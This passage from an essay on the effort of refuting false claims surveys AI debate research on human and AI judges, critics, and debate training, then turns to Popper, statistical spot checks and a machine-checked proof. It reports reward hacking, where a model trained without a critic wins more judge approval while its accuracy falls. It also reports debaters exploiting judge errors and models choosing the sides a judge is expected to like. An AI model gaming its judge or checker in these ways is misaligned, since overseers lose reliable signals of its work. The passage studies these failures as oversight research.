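Consultants corrected people about as often as debates did. Of the people who started out wrong, 16 of 39 changed their minds after hearing a consultant, compared with 19 of 54 after a debate. But consultants also talked 18 of 41 people out of a right answer, while debates did this to only 4 of 38. The main benefit of hearing an opponent in this experiment was that people who were already right were more likely to stay right. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, without making people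 more accurate on average.

The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the debate group happened to start lower. The two groups' final results differ by only 9 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Among people who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half were still wrong after the debate.

No experts had checked the statements either. The false statement about supersonic flight was that the government had paid for research and then given up on the idea. Congress did fund a supersonic airliner until 1971, so a judge had some reason to pick that statement.

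Results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most AI judges already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also instructed some to hold the wrong general belief. Among judges given that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Because these judges were told to act as if they held a false belief, those that stayed wrong may have been following instructions.

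### Panels of judges

Several judges might catch errors that one judge misses. After one experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in a chat room, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), though they became more confident.

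The researchers also set up panels of three or seven AI judges. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers planted right or wrong beliefs in the judges so that one side had a majority of one, then had them read the debate and discuss it. The table shows how often a judge in the minority switched sides.

| Panel | Right judge gives way to a wrong majority | Wrong judge gives way to a right majority |
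|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In the three-judge panels, this happened even though the minority judges who were right had reported more confidence. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference was clear only in the seven-judge panels. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

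One possible reason is that copies of a model share its blind spots, so a judge who gives way to several of them is treating one opinion as many. Goldman warned novices about the same mistake when they count experts. That doesn't explain why the copies gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges held on harder to wrong beliefs that the researchers had planted. Those planted beliefs took hold least well in the mixed panels, so the judges who were wrong there may have had less conviction to begin with, which could explain the reversal. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the reversal may not have come from mixing models.

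### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) studied when a refuter, which they call a critic, is useful. A strong AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the solver.

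They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For right solutions,

F1 = 2 × right solutions approved ÷ (all solutions approved + all right solutions).

The F1 for wrong solutions counts rejections in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 61 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, the judge's accuracy is 61%. But the F1 scores are 76% for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is 38%.

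Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1. The gains in plain accuracy come from a later update. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in debates in which the judge worked through the problem instead of summarising what it had read.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Judge checked |
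|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 10.8 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on instructions | 7.6 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 1.3 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 0.6 | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the other two pairings. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancies, but much less often when it had a critic to summarise. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so we can't tell which one matters more.

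The update also casts some doubt on how carefully the successful judges were checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the larger Qwen judge did much worse on questions the critic had got wrong. These questions were probably harder, but the researchers concede that much of the judges' behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". A judge who trusts a good critic without checking will usually be right, but the same habit would lead the judge to accept a bad critic's false claims.

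They also added three pairings on maths problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of these two, the gpt-oss judge scored 75% with debate and 68% with consultancy. It also scored 75% when it saw only the solution, so the critic had only undone the harm of letting the solver argue unopposed.

Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole exchange in 94 to 99% of cases.

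This suggests that one checkable objection can achieve most of what a long refutation would. If a 200-line program is supposed to sort any list of numbers, the critic only needs to name one list that it sorts incorrectly, and the judge can work through that case. The refutation is then far shorter than the claim. The critic still has to find the list, though, and in an obfuscated argument neither side can find the error. One example also can't show that a program always works, so in the three successful pairings, the critics mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, and judges rejected correct ones about as often as before.

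A commenter on the update objected that this was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree and so had no reason to mislead the judge. The objection seems right. Elasky and colleagues chose this design to make the comparison with consultancy fair, but we can learn little from it about critics who are trying to win.

### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about stories the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved.

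Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then tested debate on maths problems that the judge could see in full. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve the problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

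Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions as training went on, but the share of solutions that were actually right peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, that share peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to its peak. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The two extra points probably matter less than the absence of a decline. Developers who don't know the right answers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

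Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's errors, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words to keep the contest balanced. But a critic who has found a subtle mistake may need more room to explain it.

Rebuttals helped in some of these experiments. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Accuracy then fell less when the solver could reply to the critic, though the reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less computation by having a model write many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.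 Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, but the main test had only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

Training has worked less well with one of the protocols designed to handle obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover and the estimator, and found that the theory's assumptions did not hold in practice.

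### Questions without a known answer

Programming and maths are convenient for these experiments because researchers can tell whether the judge was right. But if developers already know the answers, they can train on them directly and don't need a debate. They need help with tasks such as research plans, summaries of very long documents and decisions that involve competing values. An objection to a research plan is rarely as decisive as a list that a sorting program fails to sort. Even if the critic points out a real weakness, the judge still has to decide how much it matters.

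Judges may also care more about the outcome than those in the experiments did. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, on which people tend to have weak opinions. The judges in the 2023 experiments had no strong opinions about the stories, and Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), did use moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. The researchers asked four AI models for their views on 145 such questions, then had the models debate before an AI judge. Models won more often when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, which is mildly encouraging if a model's views tend to be sound. But when they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to like. Since the questions had no agreed answers,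 the researchers could measure who won but not whether the judge had decided well.

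## When refuting costs more than claiming, and when it costs less

A critic in an AI debate may need only one short list of numbers to prove a 200-line program wrong. Vaccine researchers have checked one claim against the records of more than a million children and still face it. The two disputes also differ in who has to do the checking and in what happens to a claimant who is wrong.

| Case | Who pays for checking | Who judges | What the claimant loses if caught | Can the claimant repeat or alter the claim? | Who prevailed |
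|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gish's debates | His opponent, against a clock | The audience | Very little | Both, easily | Gish, in many early debates |
| Dover trial | Both sides, for six weeks | A federal judge | The case | Hardly, under oath | Refuters |
| curl bug reports | The maintainers | The maintainers | A username | Both | Maintainers, after many hours' work |
| £350 million bus | Officials and journalists | Voters | An official rebuke was the worst of it | Repeat | Vote Leave, perhaps for other reasons |
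| Vaccines and autism | Researchers, mostly with public money | Parents, doctors, officials | Wakefield lost his licence, others little | Both | Refuters on vaccination, less clearly on belief |
| False posts on X | Volunteers and AI note writers | Raters, then readers | Some reposts | Both | Often the claimant, because notes come late |
| Velikovsky | Specialists | Readers who can't check | Little, among admirers | Both | Refuters, among specialists |
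| Debunking chatbots | Whoever runs the chatbot | The believer | Nothing | Both, but the chatbot can keep answering | Refuters, on average |
| AI debate | The opposing AI system | A person or a weaker AI system | Its reward | Not freely, under the rules | Mixed |
| Machine-checked proof | The claimant | A computer program | Acceptance of the proof | Any change needs a new check | Claimants with valid proofs |

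The warehouse fire experiments don't fit the table because nobody in them had a stake in the claim. The other cases were chosen because they are instructive, so counting wins and losses would prove nothing. Still, refuters did well at Dover, where the claimants had to stick to what they had said and the judge expected them to provide evidence. A penalty alone achieved less in Wakefield's case. His punishment was about as severe as a doctor can get, but other people kept repeating his claim.

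### Swans, vaccines and shortest routes

How much harder a claim is to refute than to make depends partly on its logical form. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no single observation refutes the claim that some vaccine harms some children in some way. A study that finds no harm covers only particular vaccines, children and conditions, so the claimant can always suggest studying others.

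The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he pointed out that observations can contradict a universal statement but never prove it. The reverse is true of a statement that something exists. One black swan proves that black swans exist, but a thousand white ones don't prove that there are none, since nobody can search everywhere. Refuting a claim is therefore easier than proving it when the claim is about all cases, and harder when the claim is only that some case exists.

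The claim has the form that is hardest to refute, and no single case can confirm it either. One harmed child would settle the matter if the cause were as easy to recognise as a black swan, but nobody can tell by looking at an autistic child whether a vaccine was responsible.

A claimant can make such a claim testable by saying where to look. "There is a black swan on this pond" takes an afternoon to refute. Even a testable claim, if it is statistical, may take far more data to refute than the claimant had, as a commenter pointed out on *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Suppose a study of 50 people finds an effect that is only just statistically significant, so its margin of error is about as large as the effect. A second study finds no effect. To rule out an effect half the size of the original, the second study needs a margin of error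 half as large, which takes four times as many people, or 200. Ruling out an effect a tenth of the size takes 5,000.

Computing has a parallel. If someone claims to have found a round trip through 20 towns that is under 1,000 kilometres long, anyone can check it by adding up 20 distances. But showing that no such trip exists by trying every route would mean adding up about 61 quadrillion routes (19! ÷ 2). Better methods skip nearly all of them, but the work still tends to grow steeply with the number of towns.

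In mathematics the gap can be wider still. As *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains, a computer can check any fully written-out proof, but no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Such a program does exist for some simple systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

A claim can take longer to refute than to make even if a single counterexample would refute it. Gish claimed that no step-by-step route could have produced the bombardier beetle, so one plausible route was enough to answer him. Finding and explaining that route still took much longer than making the claim.

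### Whether one error is enough

The writer Elliot Temple thinks Brandolini's law is backwards. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, Temple, whose philosophy of Critical Fallibilism builds on Popper's, proposes judging an idea by whether it succeeds or fails at a particular purpose. If a bridge is supposed to carry lorries and the engineer got the strength of the steel wrong, it doesn't matter that the other 99 calculations were right.

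Discussing Brandolini's law, a dictionary of Critical Fallibilism argues that one decisive error is enough to refute an argument. The error may be in the goal, the proposed solution or the reasoning that connects them. In the dictionary's account, people think refuting is hard because they imagine arguments as a points system, where a claim with ten points in its favour needs more than ten against it. A claim made without support starts with no points, so the complete reply is "Source?", which takes less effort than the lie did.

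Some good examples support Temple's side. Mathematicians quickly dismiss most bad proofs of famous problems. Gelman accepted another example from a commenter, who pointed out that the food researcher Brian Wansink spent decades building up a body of work, and sceptics needed much less effort to show how weak it was. Another reader replied that the effort should include getting Wansink's conclusions out of conventional wisdom, because people who have never heard of him still follow his advice. The first commenter counted only the work of finding the errors, which a few specialists can do, while the second also counted the work of changing the public's habits, which they can't do alone.

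The journalist Christopher Hitchens gave the best-known version of the rule about unsupported claims in *God Is Not Great* (2007): "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." This is compatible with Brandolini's law, although the dictionary says that it contradicts it. Brandolini was writing about the work of showing that a claim is false, while Hitchens was writing about when people may ignore it. Similarly, a court can acquit a defendant for lack of evidence without proof that he is innocent.

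Gelman makes a similar distinction between evidence and truth. It would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prove that beautiful parents are no more likely than others to have daughters. It is much easier to show that the published evidence for such a link is extremely weak.

Temple and Hitchens both rely on a judge who accepts that the claimant has the burden of proof. Suppose a debater makes 20 claims of 15 seconds each, and the opponent takes five seconds to answer each one with "Source?" If the judge accepts that answer until the claimant produces a source, the opponent has dealt with five minutes of claims in 100 seconds, a third of the time it took to make them. Judge Jones at Dover came close to applying this rule. But if an audience hears "Source?" 20 times and concludes that the opponent has no answers, it has put the burden of proof on the opponent, who again needs two minutes to refute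 each claim.

Critical Fallibilism concedes that clear counterexamples aren't always available, and that a liar who invents sources can make refuters do real research. The curl report with the fake crash record is an example.

In a reply to Temple on the LessWrong copy of the essay, a commenter objects that an error may look decisive in a narrow context but not in a wider one. For example, someone who claims that all swans are white can respond to a black one by saying that it isn't really a swan, or that he only meant European swans. Popper knew about this tactic and wanted scientists to adopt rules against it. So even in the refuter's best case, a universal claim with a known counterexample, refutation depends on somebody holding the claimant to the original wording.

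A rule that lets people dismiss claims with little effort can also hurt honest claimants. *Letting it go*, a post about arguing online, compares the two minutes it takes to write a bare contradiction with the two hours that researching a reply can take, which is 60 times as long. That research falls to the person who made the original argument, who may well be right. The post recommends doing some research before contradicting anyone.

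One unconvinced reader pointed out that a theory of evolution that took two hours to develop can deserve a one-line reply if it ignores how genes work. That seems right, but the short reply is good because it gives a reason. Replying "Source?" gives no reason, and a person can do it as easily under a true claim as under a false one.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In machine-checked mathematics, the claimant does nearly all the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies tight limits on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published the proof as code for the proof checker Lean rather than as a paper. The code runs to about 17 million lines and contains some 819,000 theorems and lemmas,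 according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

A draft in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who checked ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish it. The Lean community certified the proof of the hypothesis the day after its release.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recommended asking about any such proof:

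- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

Volunteers answered the last three questions mostly by computer. They compiled the code, compared the final theorem with the statement already in Lean's public library, and ran four other kernels written independently of Lean's own. Only the first question required a person to read some mathematics, and the definition is short. A longer proof would not have helped Alpöge hide an error, because checking a million extra lines takes only more computer time.

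If the code had failed to compile, nobody would have had to find out why in order to reject the claim. Hitchens's rule works here because mathematicians agree on it and a program applies it. The claimant has to supply every step, and any missing step counts against them.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a proof written for people. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, Vakil heard from several readers who had used AI models to find problems. Torres doesn't say whether Masullo can repair them. If he can't, refuting the proof took a tiny fraction of the work of writing it.

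People can still try to cheat a proof checker. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one participant hoped that standard checks would make cranks easier to manage. Another recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, members immediately thought of many ways to fool it. A cheat might redefine a key term to make the theorem trivial, so the volunteers compared Alpöge's statement with the library's.

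A valid formal proof may also fail to show that the written argument that comes with it works, because the two may not correspond. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one.

People can't formalize most public disputes in Lean, because they would first have to agree on exactly what the claim says. Much of the argument over the £350 million, for example, was about what the number should measure.

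### Checking a few claims at random

Where nobody can check everything, people can check a sample. If a share *f* of a source's claims is false, and a refuter checks *k* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The formula assumes that the refuter can recognise a false claim and that the claimant doesn't choose which ones to check.

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 5 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
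|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

If half of a debater's claims are false, checking five at random will almost certainly expose a false one, whether he made 20 claims or 2,000. This answer to a Gish gallop takes the least work, because the number of checks needed no longer grows with the number of claims.

But one error doesn't show that a source is careless. Checking five claims from a fairly reliable speaker, who is wrong 5% of the time, would still turn up at least one error about 23% of the time. Two errors in five are much stronger evidence of carelessness, because a speaker who is wrong half the time will make at least two in 81% of such samples, compared with only 2% for the reliable speaker.

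According to Wikipedia's article on Brandolini's law, a researcher who is repeatedly caught out loses credibility, and people then recognise that researcher's later bullshit more easily. This helps only if people generalise from the claims already refuted and remember who made them. Eugenie Scott's "Yeah, but" listeners didn't generalise, and curl's reporters could avoid being recognised by opening a new account.

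The bottom row shows why random checks are nearly useless against a long argument with one hidden flaw, such as an obfuscated argument in an AI debate. One false claim in 1,000 invalidates a proof, though it would hardly matter in an encyclopedia. It is simpler to check every step, as Lean does, or to find someone who knows where to look.

The bottom row also applies to rare harms. If a vaccine unmistakably harmed one child in 1,000, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 vaccinated children to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. If it harmed one in a million, they would need to follow about three million, while the claimant would only have to change a word. Autism also occurs without vaccines, so testing whether a vaccine causes it requires far more children than these figures suggest.

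Spot checks can discourage false claims as well as expose them. Lying stops paying when

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from the lie.

If readers check one claim in ten, the loss from being caught has to be more than ten times the gain from making a false claim to deter people from making one. If ten readers each check a random tenth of the claims, together they will catch 65% of the false ones, and a loss of 1.6 times the gain is enough. Someone posting under a disposable name has almost nothing to lose, so even frequent checks won't deter him.

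### When an answer is worth the time

Scott Alexander's 2025 essay "If It's Worth Your Time To Lie, It's Worth My Time To Correct It" defends people who correct small exaggerations. Suppose someone says that a criminal committed ten murders when the true number is six. Anyone who objects looks pedantic or, worse, sympathetic to the murderer. But the speaker presumably said ten because six seemed less persuasive, so the difference matters enough to correct.

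Alexander also thinks that small exaggerations grow if nobody challenges them. His example is people saying that Donald Trump might put all minorities in camps and murder them. He then admits that he exaggerated what he had heard, and asks whether readers would have challenged him.

He is right that these details matter, but the title ignores the difference in time. A lie that takes ten seconds to tell may take an hour to correct, and being worth the liar's ten seconds doesn't make it worth the hour. The argument works best for people who already know the right number and can give it in one sentence. It also assumes they correct their own side. Someone who fixes only the other side's exaggerations can leave readers with a more distorted picture, even if every correction is accurate.

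Sometimes it is better not to answer. One reader of *Letting it go* suggested ignoring objections that are obviously wrong, since everyone else can see why. That advice suits a forum of well-informed people but not a public debate with Gish. A commenter on Gelman's post preferred to point out bullshit without refuting it, because a careful rebuttal takes it too seriously. But he conceded that somebody did need to refute the claim that Social Security, the American state pension, was about to disappear. He had heard it for decades, and so many young people now believed it that it needed an answer.

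Refuting an obscure claim may also spread it to people who had never heard it. Another commenter blamed a television report for spreading Morgellons disease, a condition in which people believe that fibres are growing out of their skin. The report was meant to explain that there was no evidence for the disease, but by this account a surge of viewers then thought they had found fibres on themselves. The commenter gave no figures for the surge, so the story is only a reason for caution. The risk hardly applies to a claim that most of the country already knows, such as the one on the bus.

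A refuter can make a rough estimate before starting:

time per person persuaded = time spent ÷ (readers × share who change their minds).

If a refutation takes six hours to write and 3% of its 2,000 undecided readers change their minds, it persuades 60 people, at six minutes of work each. If the refuter instead sends it privately to one committed believer who has a 1% chance of changing his mind, the expected effort is 600 hours per person persuaded. Many people who feel that refuting is hopeless are spending their time on such readers, perhaps because believers keep replying.
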